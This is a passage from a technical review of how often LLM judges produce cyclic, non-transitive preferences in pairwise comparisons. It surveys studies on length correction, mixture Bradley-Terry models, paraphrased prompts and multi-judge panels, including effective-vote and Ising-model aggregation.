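| No correction for answer length | 35 | 30 |
| Correction for answer length | 17 | 13 |

With the length correction, the Kendall correlation rose from 82.1 to 86.3 percent and the Spearman correlation from 95.0 to 96.4 percent. The improvement likely comes from basing each model's score on comparisons with nineteen opponents instead of one. It can't come from resolving cycles between models, because there were none.

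Correcting for length helped much more than the tournament did. Adding opponents can't remove a judge's bias that affects every comparison, and without the length correction, Yi-Large-Preview came first under both methods, although it was sixth in Chatbot Arena.

A full tournament with 190 pairs, 805 instructions and four calls per comparison takes more than 600,000 calls. Xu and colleagues therefore propose Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking, which is based on Swiss-system tournaments and needs fewer comparisons. It adds models one at a time. Each new model first faces a random opponent. After each match, the system updates the scores and picks the closest-scoring opponent that the new model has not yet faced. The twentieth model faces five opponents instead of nineteen. The rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena almost as well as those from the full tournament. But skipping pairs leaves many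 triples incomplete, so they can't be checked for cycles.

### Counting cycles by document

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, kept the verdicts on each item separate. They took 30 news articles from SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings, and used eight summaries of each. That gives 28 pairs and 56 triples per document. Four judges compared the summaries on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, three times per pair. The results for coherence were:

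| Judge | Cyclic triples | Documents with a cycle | Expected if cycles were independent | Cyclic triples in the worst document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8% | 33.3% | 36% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% | 46.7% | 55% | 7.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.2% | 50.0% | 71% | 14.3% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 4.1% | 50.0% | 90% | 30.4% |

The share of affected documents is large mostly because each document has 56 triples and a single cyclic one is enough to mark it. Gupta and Kumar argue instead that the low overall rates hide widespread inconsistency. The fourth column shows the share of documents that would have a cycle if cyclic triples occurred independently at the same overall rate. The actual shares are lower, so the cycles are concentrated in fewer documents than chance would suggest.

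Part of this clustering occurs because one odd verdict can create several cycles. If a judge ranks eight summaries consistently except that it prefers the worst to the best, six triples become cyclic. Mistral-Small's worst document, with 17 cyclic triples, needs more explanation. Coin flips would give 14 on average, and the maximum is 20.

On the other criteria, the highest share of documents with a cycle was 66.7 percent, for Llama-3.1-70B on fluency. Nearly all the summaries were fluent, so the judges had little to distinguish them by. This fits the finding that cycles are more common among answers of similar quality. The average share of affected documents ranges from 45 to 58 percent across criteria and from 43 to 55 percent across judges, so the cycle counts don't support Gupta and Kumar's conclusion that the criterion matters more than the judge.

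The paper doesn't report swapping the order of the summaries, so position bias could have distorted these rates in either direction. If the summaries always appeared in the same order, a judge that always picked the first one would look perfectly transitive.

They also tried to repair the cycles by reversing as few verdicts as possible. Overall, the repaired rankings of the eight summarising systems agreed with human ratings no better than rankings based on counting wins. For coherence, Mistral-Small's ranking matched the human order on 15 of 28 pairs, about what chance would give, even though 96 percent of its triples were transitive.

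Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, found higher rates when judges compared long answers to open-ended questions. GPT-4o was non-transitive in 4.7 percent of cases, Llama-4-Scout in 12.2 percent and Gemini-2.5-flash in 15.3 percent. The paper doesn't give the number of triples, and it seems to calculate these rates over testable triples only. It calls a triple testable if the first two verdicts form a chain, such as A over B and B over C, which the third verdict can confirm or break. Every cyclic triple is testable, but only about a third of transitive triples are if the answers come in random order. If the rates do cover only testable triples, the rates over all triples would be roughly 1.6, 4.4 and 5.7 percent, much closer to those for the summaries.

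The three judges matched human preferences between 68 and 69 percent of the time, even though their cycle rates differed threefold.

### Training a judge on filtered verdicts

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, tried to train cycles out of a judge. They report a non-transitivity rate of 68 percent for Qwen2.5-Max, which is far higher than the rates above but measures something different. They treat the verdicts on seven answers to a question as a network of arrows between the answers. If the judge's choice changes when two answers swap places, the arrow between them runs both ways. An answer counts as non-transitive if it belongs to a group of three or more in which following the arrows can lead from any answer to every other. Groups in which all the answers tie don't count.

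A single tie can put every answer in such a group. Suppose a judge ranks seven answers consistently, except that its verdict on the top and bottom answers flips when they swap positions in the prompt, so that pair counts as a tie. All seven then count as non-transitive, and the rate is 100 percent even though there is no true cycle.

Yu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Max compare answers from 14 models to produce training data. Within each group of connected answers, they ordered the answers by wins and threw out the verdicts that contradicted this order, about 20 percent of the data. They trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the rest and tested it on answers from seven other models. Its non-transitivity rate averaged 50.5 percent, compared with 64.3 percent when they trained it on all the data. Removing a random 20 percent had little effect, so the smaller dataset doesn't explain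 the improvement.

In effect, they pooled one judge's verdicts into a ranking and taught another judge to reproduce it. The filter discards at least one of the two verdicts whenever swapping the answers' order changes the judge's choice, so the new judge may have learned mainly to pay less attention to order. The training made the judge more consistent but not clearly more accurate. Its agreement with human annotators rose only from 66.5 to 67.1 percent on about 650 questions, which could easily be chance.

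Yu and colleagues also point out that a single judge's criteria can act like voters. If the judge prefers whichever answer wins on two of the three criteria of rigour, vividness and richness, its verdicts can form a cycle even when it makes no random errors.

### Newer judges and the meaning of ties

In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) tested GPT-5.4-nano, GPT-5.4-mini and two sizes each of Ministral 3 and Gemma 3. The GPT-5.4 and Ministral 3 models are newer than the judges in the other studies of answer quality, but all six models are small. The judges compared 200 school texts for ease of understanding and 200 student essays for quality. They compared each pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie.

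The rate of strict cycles was 0.0 percent for all six judges on both sets of texts. The other reported percentages are consistent with samples of 243 and 225 triples, so a true rate of about 1 percent could have gone unnoticed. Still, the result agrees with the earlier one for GPT-4-Turbo in that strict cycles almost disappear once flipped verdicts count as ties. In the GPT-4-Turbo data, only one instruction in 805 had a cycle that didn't involve a flipped verdict.

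The most common violation was a tie between A and B, a tie between B and C, and a clear preference between A and C. It occurred in 3.6 to 29.3 percent of triples. This pattern needn't be a mistake. Someone may be unable to tell a 100-gram weight from a 105-gram one, or a 105-gram weight from a 110-gram one, and still be able to tell the 100-gram weight from the 110-gram one.

Brocai and Becker also checked whether more transitive judges produce rankings closer to human ratings. Across the twelve combinations of judge and text collection, the correlation between transitivity violations and ranking accuracy was −0.61, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Accuracy correlated much more strongly, at 0.90, with how often a judge kept its verdict after a swap when people had rated the two texts far apart.

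The smaller Gemma model's results show how weak the link between transitivity violations and accuracy can be. The model changed its choice on 78 percent of the pairs of school texts, and 27 percent of its triples were non-transitive. Yet its ranking correlated with the human one at 0.68, close to GPT-5.4-nano's 0.69. It changed its choice on 91 percent of the pairs in the quarter that people had rated closest together and on 54 percent in the quarter rated farthest apart. Brocai and Becker conclude that its verdicts on the distant pairs were still enough to recover a comparable ranking. Under the Bradley-Terry model, reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood by exactly the difference between the two texts' scores, so reversing one between texts with similar scores barely changes the log-likelihood.

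In practice, one judge can be more consistent than another within a run but less stable between runs. Among the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models that Pokharel and colleagues tested, Llama's verdicts had the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings changed least from one run to the next.

Evidence on larger models is more limited. Brocai and Becker cite SAGE, a 2025 benchmark on which even top judges failed about a quarter of difficult cases. In the moral-choice experiments by Wasson and colleagues, GPT-5.2 and Gemini produced a transitive ranking on a set of the most severe violations. With Llama 4, the same three moral principles formed a cycle in both presentation orders. If both cycles run in the same direction, averaging the two orders would leave the cycle in place.

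## Repeated samples of one model treated as votes

A language model that gets the same question many times often gives different verdicts, and researchers can pool these samples like the ballots of a committee. A cycle in the pooled verdicts can have several causes. The model may have one ordering and make random errors, in which case more samples will remove the cycle. It may switch between several consistent orderings from one sample to the next, so that pooling creates the cycle. Or it may lean towards A over B, B over C and C over A, with no ordering behind these leanings. Collecting more samples can't distinguish the last two causes, because the cycle persists under both.

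Chawla and colleagues argue that models switch between orderings. Models learn from text by millions of authors with incompatible values, and then from annotators who may apply different standards to the same comparison. Chawla and colleagues claim only that models behave as if they held several orderings, and don't say how a model would store them.

### Testing for a single ordering

They tested seven open-weight models (ones that anyone can download and run) with 7 to 35 billion parameters. Each model compared 50 items in each of four tasks: which of two jokes is funnier, which of two people a driverless car should sacrifice, which of two US cities has more inhabitants, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. The driverless-car dilemmas come from the Moral Machine, a large experiment on human moral choices. The models judged each of the 1,225 possible pairs in a task under four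 wordings and in both orders, with several samples for each of these eight conditions. Two of the wordings gave the model a role, such as a professional comedian.

Their statistic D is the average shortfall from strong stochastic transitivity, over all triples of items i, j, k in order of average win rate:

D = average of max(0, max(p(i,j), p(j,k)) − p(i,k))

Here p(i,j) is the share of samples that chose i over j. D is positive in almost any real data. If all three true probabilities are 0.7, strong stochastic transitivity holds, but the third observed share will be below the larger of the other two about two thirds of the time by chance.

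The researchers therefore needed to know how large D would be if a model had one set of scores and independent noise. They fitted a curve that gives the probability of choosing one item over another from the difference in their average win rates. The curve can have any shape that never falls as the difference grows and that gives 0.5 at zero. From this curve they simulated 1,000 datasets with the same number of comparisons per pair as the real one, and counted how many had a D at least as large as the observed value.

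Nearly every model had a larger D than the simulations on nearly every task. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

Mixing different wordings or orders could cause this excess, so the researchers repeated the test within each of the eight conditions. For all 27 model–task pairs they list, the excess over the simulations was significant at the 5 percent level in every condition. The median excess across conditions was 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine but only 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. With 19,600 triples, even a trivial excess can be statistically significant.

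The researchers did not run the same check for labels. The published procedure draws two random letters once per pair, one for each item, and keeps them in all eight conditions. A model that favours some letters over others would therefore be biased towards the same item in a pair even when the wording or order changed. The direction of this bias would vary from pair to pair, and neither control would detect it.

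### One ordering with unequal noise

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering with independent, identically distributed noise can explain the choices. This conclusion depends on the noise being identically distributed, because a single ordering can violate strong stochastic transitivity if the noise is larger for some items than for others.

Suppose a model's estimates of the sizes of cities A, B and C average 1, 0.5 and 0 on some scale. Its estimates of A and B each have a standard deviation of 0.1, but its estimate of C has a standard deviation of 2. If the noise is normal and independent, the model chooses A over B almost every time, B over C 60 percent of the time and A over C 69 percent of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the last figure to be at least as high as the first, which is nearly 100 percent. It falls short by about 31 percentage points, even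 though the model has one underlying ordering and all three majorities agree with it.

This is a realistic possibility for the factual tasks, where a model will know some cities or isotopes much better than others. Another possibility is noise that is correlated between items, which Chawla and colleagues acknowledge their method can't distinguish from multiple orderings.

Their terminology can also mislead. They say the test rejects all random utility models, by which they mean models that add independent noise from one distribution to fixed scores. Economists also use the term for any probability distribution over rankings. In this wider sense, a lottery among the three judges who rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB is a random utility model, and it violates even weak stochastic transitivity. The mixture of orderings that Chawla and colleagues propose as the alternative is also a random utility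 model in this sense.

### Fitting several orderings

Their mixture Bradley-Terry model gives every item a separate score in each of up to five orderings. For each comparison, the model first picks an ordering k with probability π(k). With probability α(k) it then flips a coin, and otherwise it follows the usual Bradley-Terry formula with that ordering's scores u(i,k):

P(i beats j) = Σ π(k) × [α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) / (1 + exp(−(u(i,k) − u(j,k))))]

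The coin flip is there because language models often refuse to choose in hard cases, or state that they are picking at random.

Two orderings are enough to produce a cycle if one of them is noisy. Suppose a model follows the ordering B, C, A with near certainty 40 percent of the time, and the reverse ordering A, C, B, with scores of 1, 0 and −1, the other 60 percent. Under the second ordering, A beats B with probability 0.88, and A beats C and C beats B with probability 0.73 each. Overall, A beats B 53 percent of the time, B beats C 56 percent and C beats A 56 percent. The second ordering prevails on A against B, where its scores are furthest apart, and the first prevails on the other two pairs, where the second ordering's scores are closer.

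To summarise each fit, Chawla and colleagues calculate an effective number of orderings, exp(−Σ π(k) ln π(k)). It is 2 if two orderings have equal weight and about 1.4 if the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. An asterisk marks the fits in which the estimation algorithm converged poorly:

| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
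| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

The number measures how evenly the weight is spread, so two nearly identical orderings with equal weight also count as two.

Human answers to the Moral Machine give 2.57. The largest human ordering, with 59 percent of the weight, gives priority to children and pregnant women. Another, with 26 percent, gives priority to doctors, executives and people who obey the crossing signal. A mixture is the natural description of these answers because they come from many people. Gemma 4 31B has a single ordering that resembles the largest human one, with a correlation of 0.68.

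On factual questions, the orderings look more like confusion about particular items. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranks Denver, the nineteenth-largest US city, third in two orderings with a combined weight of 41 percent, and forty-first in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion and distinguish it from the plural values they see in the moral task. The mixture model can represent uncertainty about Denver only by adding a complete ordering of all 50 cities, so a high number of orderings on this task needn't mean that the language model has several coherent views of how the cities rank.

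### How well the mixture explains the violations

Eight of the 28 fits have an effective number of 1.00, although the test rejected a single ordering with equal noise in all eight cases. OLMo on half-lives has only one ordering, yet its excess of 0.077 is one of the largest in the study. The excess averages 0.033 across the eight single-ordering fits, compared with 0.041 for the other nineteen listed pairs. Much of what produces the violations is therefore present even where the mixture model fits only one ordering. Unequal noise and a preference for certain letters would both fit this pattern.

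Predictions on held-out pairs are better evidence for the mixture. The researchers removed all comparisons for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the models to the rest and predicted the missing results, repeating this until every pair had been left out once. Extra parameters can help a model fit the data it has seen, but they improve predictions on new pairs only if they capture something real. The mixture matched or beat a single Bradley-Terry ordering, with or without coin flips, in most cases. Its gains were largest on the Moral Machine and half-lives. On jokes and cities, they were small or absent, even though the table lists two to five orderings for several language models on those topics. The comparison also omitted the most important alternative to rule out, a single ordering with unequal noise.

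The estimated number of orderings is least reliable when it is high. In tests on simulated data, the method recovered a single ordering almost perfectly. With five orderings, the estimated scores still correlated with the true ones at 0.95, but the errors were larger, mostly in the orderings with little weight. Recovery also failed when there were many similar orderings or when coin flips dominated. DeepSeek on the Moral Machine and OLMo on city populations, at nearly five orderings each, are in the range where the method is weakest. The simulated data came from the mixture model itself, so these tests only measure how well the method works if that model is true.

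A simpler check, which needs no fitting, is to test the triangle inequality for mixtures of rankings. The inequality also applies to the mixture Bradley-Terry model, because a Bradley-Terry model and a coin flip are each equivalent to a lottery over rankings. If a model's choices violate the inequality by more than sampling error, no number of orderings can explain them. Chawla and colleagues don't report this check.

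A more serious problem is that each sample in the experiment answers only one comparison, so the data never show a single sample ranking A, B and C consistently. The orderings are inferred from pooled shares. Asking for all three comparisons within one sample would give more direct evidence, although a model might then make its later answers agree with its earlier ones. Chawla and colleagues suggest looking for the orderings in the models' written reasoning or internal activations.

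### Averaging grades or counting verdicts

The pooling method also affects whether repeated samples produce a cycle. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, asked GPT-4o and three smaller models to grade answers from 1 to 9. They read the probability of each grade from the model's output, which gives the same information as a very large number of sampled grades. One can compare two answers by their average grades, or by repeatedly drawing a grade for each and counting which answer wins more often.

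These rules can disagree. Suppose a judge gives each of three answers one of three grades, all equally likely:

| Answer | Low grade | Middle grade | High grade | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 |

If the judge grades each answer independently, A gets a higher grade than B in five of the nine possible combinations. B also beats C in five, and C beats A in five. The most frequent verdicts therefore form a cycle, while the average grades are tied. If A instead gets its 9 and C its 3 with probability 0.34 each, and their other grades have probability 0.33 each, the averages for A, B and C become 5.04, 5.00 and 4.98. The averages now rank the answers A, B, C, but the most frequent verdicts still form the same cycle.

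The averages can't cycle because each answer has a single number, as with grades from several judges. Counting verdicts ignores how far apart the grades were, so A's large lead when it gets a 9 counts the same as its lead of 2 over 1. The columns of the table reproduce the three-judge example. The low grades rank the answers C, A, B, the middle grades B, C, A, and the high grades A, B, C. One rule that Wang and colleagues tested compares the answers at each matching point of their grade distributions and counts the wins, which amounts to a majority vote among these columns. They note that both this rule and the count of sampled wins can produce intransitive preferences.

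Ruling out cycles did not reduce accuracy. On RewardBench, a set of almost 3,000 pairs of answers in which the better one is known, GPT-4o was right 88.0 percent of the time with averages and 87.8 percent with counted wins. Llama-3.1-8B was right 79.3 and 78.9 percent of the time. Comparing only the most likely grade of each answer also prevents cycles, but so many answers tied that accuracy fell to 84.0 percent for GPT-4o and 72.2 percent for Llama. These judges date from 2024, but averages can't cycle whichever model is used.

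The guarantee holds only if the judge grades each answer alone. If it grades two answers together, A's grade may depend on whether it appears beside B or C, and then the average differences can cycle too. Averaging the probabilities of pairwise verdicts can also produce a cycle. Suppose a judge chooses A over B with probability 0.9 when A comes first and 0.2 when B comes first, and treats B against C and C against A the same way. Taking the more likely verdict in each order and then combining them gives three ties. Averaging the probabilities first favors A over B, B over C and C over A, each at 0.55, which is a strict cycle.

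Wang and colleagues still found that averaging first was more accurate. With Llama-3.1-8B, which could also declare a tie, accuracy on RewardBench was 73.1 percent when they averaged the two orders before taking the most likely verdict, but 56.7 percent when they took a verdict in each order and then combined them. Most of the lost accuracy comes from ties, which score half a point. A pipeline that combines verdicts late may therefore report fewer strict cycles simply because it has turned informative preferences into ties.

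Reading probabilities is also a poor substitute for repeated samples if the judge writes out its reasoning first, because the probabilities then depend on the one argument it has written. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's grades on RewardBench was 0.10 without written reasoning and 0.04 with it. Fresh samples could follow other arguments and reach other grades, and Chawla and colleagues were looking for those differences.

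### Paraphrasing the question and discarding cyclic results

Varying the question is another way to obtain many verdicts from one judge. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, took the 80 open-ended questions in the MT-Bench benchmark and had GPT-5.2 write four paraphrases of each. Twenty language models answered all five versions. Two judges, GPT-5 and M-Prometheus-14B, a smaller open model trained to evaluate text, each compared every pair of answers to each version, which gave 400 sets of 190 verdicts per judge.

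Huang and colleagues then counted the cycles of three and four models in each set. In each of the benchmark's eight categories, they kept the 25 of 50 sets with the fewest cycles. They drew 20 of these at a time, added up the wins and fitted a Bradley-Terry model. Their cycle count includes patterns with ties, such as two ties and one clear preference, which need not be errors.

Paraphrasing didn't reduce cycles by itself. It usually produced more of them than repeated sampling of the original question. The average falls only when the filter discards the sets with the most cycles, and it would fall in the same way if those cycles had nothing to do with quality. A better test is whether the filter improves the final ranking. Huang and colleagues compared their rankings with Chatbot Arena, and their results correspond to these average Spearman correlations:

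| Verdicts used | GPT-5 | M-Prometheus-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases, sets with fewest cycles | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Paraphrases, no filter | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Original questions, one answer per model | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Original questions, repeated answers, sets with fewest cycles | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The filter helped on average, but unevenly. With GPT-5 as the judge, almost all the improvement over unfiltered paraphrases came from two of the eight categories, writing and information extraction. In humanities the filter made the ranking clearly worse.

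Cycle counts can be a misleading measure of quality. In the last row, repeated answers to the original questions usually had fewer cycles than the paraphrases but gave the worst rankings. Huang and colleagues suggest that random variation in the answers made close contests look like clear wins. They take the poor result as evidence for paraphrasing, but the models also answered the paraphrases with randomness switched off and the repeated questions with it switched on. With randomness off, one answer per model to the original questions did nearly as well as the unfiltered paraphrases under GPT-5. Randomness is therefore a more likely cause of the poor rankings than the lack of paraphrases.

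Huang and colleagues also prove that filtering can help if there is one true order and the judge errs independently on every pair, choosing correctly with probability 1/2 + p. When the number of models n is large, a majority vote over complete sets of verdicts recovers the whole order once there are slightly more than 4 ln n / ln(1/(1 − 4p²)) sets. If every set is free of cycles, half as many are enough. For twenty models and a judge that is right 70 percent of the time, the formulas give about 69 and 34 sets.

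Under the same assumptions, however, only about one set in 10²⁵ would have no cycles, so the practical method keeps the better half instead. The proof also assumes that cycles are errors. If a judge's cycles come from several stable orderings, as Chawla and colleagues propose, the filter removes the sets in which those orderings conflict most visibly. Huang and colleagues accept that the result is then a projection onto a single scale, and that there may be no true overall order to recover.

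## Panels of different judges

Asking one model again can't correct a mistake it makes every time. Adding different models might, if they don't share the mistake, and developers usually build panels for that reason. But different models may also apply different standards, which can create Condorcet cycles. A panel can therefore have more or fewer cycles than its members.

### Pooling rules for a panel

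Most panels either take a majority vote on each pair or average the members' probabilities. Averaging gives more influence to judges with extreme probabilities, whether or not they are right more often. Neither rule prevents cycles. Ma and colleagues show that averaging the vote margins of three judges who rank the answers ABC, BCA and CAB still gives a cycle.

A developer who knows how accurate the judges are can weight their votes. If the judges err independently, the best weight for a judge that is right with probability p is proportional to ln(p/(1−p)). A judge that is right 90 percent of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one that is right 70 percent of the time gets 0.85, so the better judge outvotes two of the weaker ones combined. Weights don't remove the cycle among the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB unless one judge has at least half of the total weight. A judge with more than half decides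 every pair alone.

### Learning each judge's reliability

Accuracy weights require labelled data. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, propose BT-sigma, a version of the Bradley-Terry model that estimates each judge's reliability from the comparisons alone:

P(judge k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(i) − u(j)) / σ(k)))

All judges share the scores u, but each has its own σ. If answer i scores one point higher than another answer, a judge with σ = 0.5 should prefer it with probability 0.88, and a judge with σ = 2 with probability 0.62. The fit estimates the scores and the σ values together, and a judge's influence on the scores is proportional to 1/σ. Without σ, fitting the model to all the judges' probabilities gives the same scores as averaging the probabilities first.

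The panel consisted of eight small open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They compared 16 summaries of each of 100 news articles from SummEval, and six replies in each of 60 conversations from a dataset called Topical-Chat. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and rated it on four criteria. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between the resulting rankings and human ratings:

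| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Panel, average win probability | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| Panel, Bradley-Terry on probabilities | 0.494 | 0.585 |
| Panel, BT-sigma on probabilities | 0.505 | 0.598 |
| Panel, BT-sigma on plain verdicts | 0.483 | 0.602 |
| Gemma-2-9B alone, Bradley-Terry on probabilities | 0.504 | 0.594 |
| Gemma-2-9B alone, Bradley-Terry on plain verdicts | 0.500 | 0.637 |

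BT-sigma improved on ordinary Bradley-Terry by about 0.01 on both datasets, and on six of the eight criteria. Most of the gain over plain averaging came from fitting a Bradley-Terry model at all. The panel also did little or no better than its best member. On SummEval it tied with Gemma-2-9B, and on Topical-Chat Gemma's plain verdicts beat every version of the panel. (Choosing Gemma in advance would have required human ratings, or some other way to spot the best judge.)

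BT-sigma assumes that there is one true ranking and that judges differ only in how clearly they see it. It fails badly when judges have different standards. Suppose three judges rank the answers ABC, BCA and CAB, all with complete certainty. Ordinary Bradley-Terry gives the answers equal scores. BT-sigma fits the verdicts better if it reproduces one judge's ranking, with σ near zero for that judge and so large for the other two that their verdicts are treated as coin flips. It predicts three of the nine verdicts almost perfectly and the other six at 50 percent, and no other fit has a higher likelihood. The cycle disappears because the model adopts one judge's ranking and disregards the other two, but the data don't determine which judge's ranking it adopts.

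Qian and colleagues find that judges with a high 1/σ tend to have few cycles. The Pearson correlation between 1/σ and the absence of cycles is 0.90 on SummEval and 0.93 on Topical-Chat. With only eight judges, one poor judge can inflate a Pearson correlation, but the rank correlations are also high, at 0.95 and 0.90. 1/σ correlates less strongly with a judge's agreement with people, at 0.72 and 0.67.

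But their cycle rates probably include position bias. The average rate for the engagingness of the Topical-Chat replies is 0.44, yet with six replies and one verdict per pair, at most 8 of the 20 triples can be cyclic, a rate of 0.40. The count probably uses the judges' raw preferences, before averaging over the two orders. The formula counts loops in both directions, and a judge that always picks the first answer shown creates both loops in every triple. Averaging would bring that judge's probabilities close to 0.5, which raises its σ, so position bias could produce much of the correlation between σ and cycles.

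Qian and colleagues also argue that pooling reduces inconsistency. They found that plain verdicts gave better rankings than probabilities for several single judges, but that probabilities gave better rankings for the whole panel. They attribute the single-judge result to inconsistent probabilities. The panel result fits that explanation, but it is indirect evidence because it doesn't measure how often the pooled verdicts form cycles.

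### Nine judges and two effective votes

If judges make the same mistakes, no weighting can recover the correct answer from their votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often this happens with nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main task, the judges read two sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli used 1,000 sentence pairs from the MNLI dataset, each labelled by 100 people, and took the most common human label as correct.

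The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0 percent of the time. To estimate what independent judges would achieve, Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much people disagreed about them and measured each judge's error rates within each group. The majority vote of simulated judges with the same error rates but independent votes was right about 94 percent of the time.

The study also expresses the overlap in errors as an effective number of votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the formula is:

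effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/4.13, or 2.18, independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this effective number above 1/0.391, about 2.6. Choosing models from different developers didn't help much. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, while the two OpenAI models correlated at 0.44. Asking for written reasoning lowered the effective number to 1.94.

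Kohli repeated the analysis on two more datasets of sentence pairs and on RewardBench, where the judges pick the better of two answers:

| Task | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Predicted if independent | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

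Comparing the panel with its best judge is a hard test, because identifying the best judge requires the correct answers. On MNLI, the nine judges averaged 67.5 percent accuracy, so the panel clearly beat a judge picked at random.

More elaborate pooling rules closed little of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy. The Dawid–Skene method, which infers each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement, closed 10.5 percent of the gap on AlphaNLI but did worse than a simple majority on MNLI. Weights based on known accuracy made almost no difference. Weights chosen to offset the correlations closed 20.6 percent of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7 to 86.2 percent.

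The 94 percent prediction is probably too high a standard. Three groups are a crude measure of difficulty, and an item that misleads every judge produces correlated errors even if the judges have nothing else in common. In Kohli's human comparison, ten labels drawn independently from the human answers to each MNLI item were worth only 5.8 effective votes, because some items are harder than others. The nine models were still well below that. On MNLI, 36 of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong were among the third that people disagreed about most, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings. RewardBench has less of this problem because it doesn't rely on a vote among annotators, and the judges' effective number was even lower there.

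*LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of human preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, provides another result against simple pooling. The majority vote of eight untrained judges matched the human labels 47.9 and 50.4 percent of the time in two tests. One small model trained on human preferences reached 50.5 and 55.8 percent. That model wasn't on the panel, so the result is better evidence about the value of training than about whether a panel beats its best member.

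### What shared errors do to cycles

Kohli measured accuracy, not cycles, so the cycle rates here are inferred. If a judge is right with probability p on every pair, independently across pairs, a share p(1−p) of triples is cyclic. With the accuracies measured on RewardBench, this simple model gives cycles in 0.5 percent of triples for a majority vote of nine independent judges, 4.3 percent for the best single judge and 6.8 percent for the actual majority. A panel could therefore be less transitive than its best member even if no cycle came from conflicting standards.

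These percentages are only illustrations. RewardBench consists of separate pairs, so it has no triples to check, and a judge's errors on related pairs are rarely independent. Errors from a shared preference for longer answers cause no cycles, but a shared mistake only on A against C causes a cycle that voting can't remove. The effective number of votes is the same in both cases because it measures how errors are correlated across judges, not how one judge's errors on different pairs are related.

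Similarity between judges also makes Condorcet cycles less likely. If nine transitive judges all give the same ranking on half of the triples and rank at random on the rest, the majority is cyclic in 3.9 percent of triples, half the rate for purely random rankings. A panel of similar models is therefore unlikely to create new cycles, though it is bad at removing those its members already have.

Voting can also strengthen a shared error. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examines fact-checking cases in which the evidence conflicts and a judge should decline to take a side. On the AVeriTeC dataset, a single judge took a side in 84.0 percent of these cases and a majority of three judges did so in 88.7 percent. In most cases all three judges took a side, so the majority had no dissent to overrule. On a second dataset, voting had no clear effect. Voting strengthens a shared tendency towards cyclic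 preferences in the same way.

### Allowing for dependence and for faulty judges

A pooling rule can also model the dependence between judges directly. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) treats each verdict as a yes or no and uses the Ising model from physics to describe how the verdicts are related. Each judge has a bias towards yes that depends on the correct answer, and each pair of judges has a coupling that makes them more or less likely to both vote yes.

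If the couplings between judges are the same whichever answer is correct, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that account for the dependence. If the couplings change with the correct answer, the best rule also depends on which judges agree. In an extreme example, every judge votes yes half the time regardless of the correct answer. When the correct answer is yes, most judges vote the same way, sometimes yes and sometimes no, and when it is no, they split about evenly. A rule that assumes independence gives every vote zero weight. A rule that uses only the size of the majority is almost always right if the panel is large enough.

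Balasubramanian and colleagues tested their method with ten judges, including Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, on judgments of relevance, toxicity and summary quality. They report that it outperformed the classical methods on all three.

Knowing which judges agree with each other should be less useful for pairwise comparisons. Swapping the names of A and B reverses every vote and the correct answer, but any two judges who agreed still agree. When the names are arbitrary, the Ising model's couplings must therefore be the same for both answers, and the best rule under the model is a weighted vote. Correcting for dependence between judges may make each verdict more accurate, but a weighted vote applied one pair at a time can still produce a cycle.

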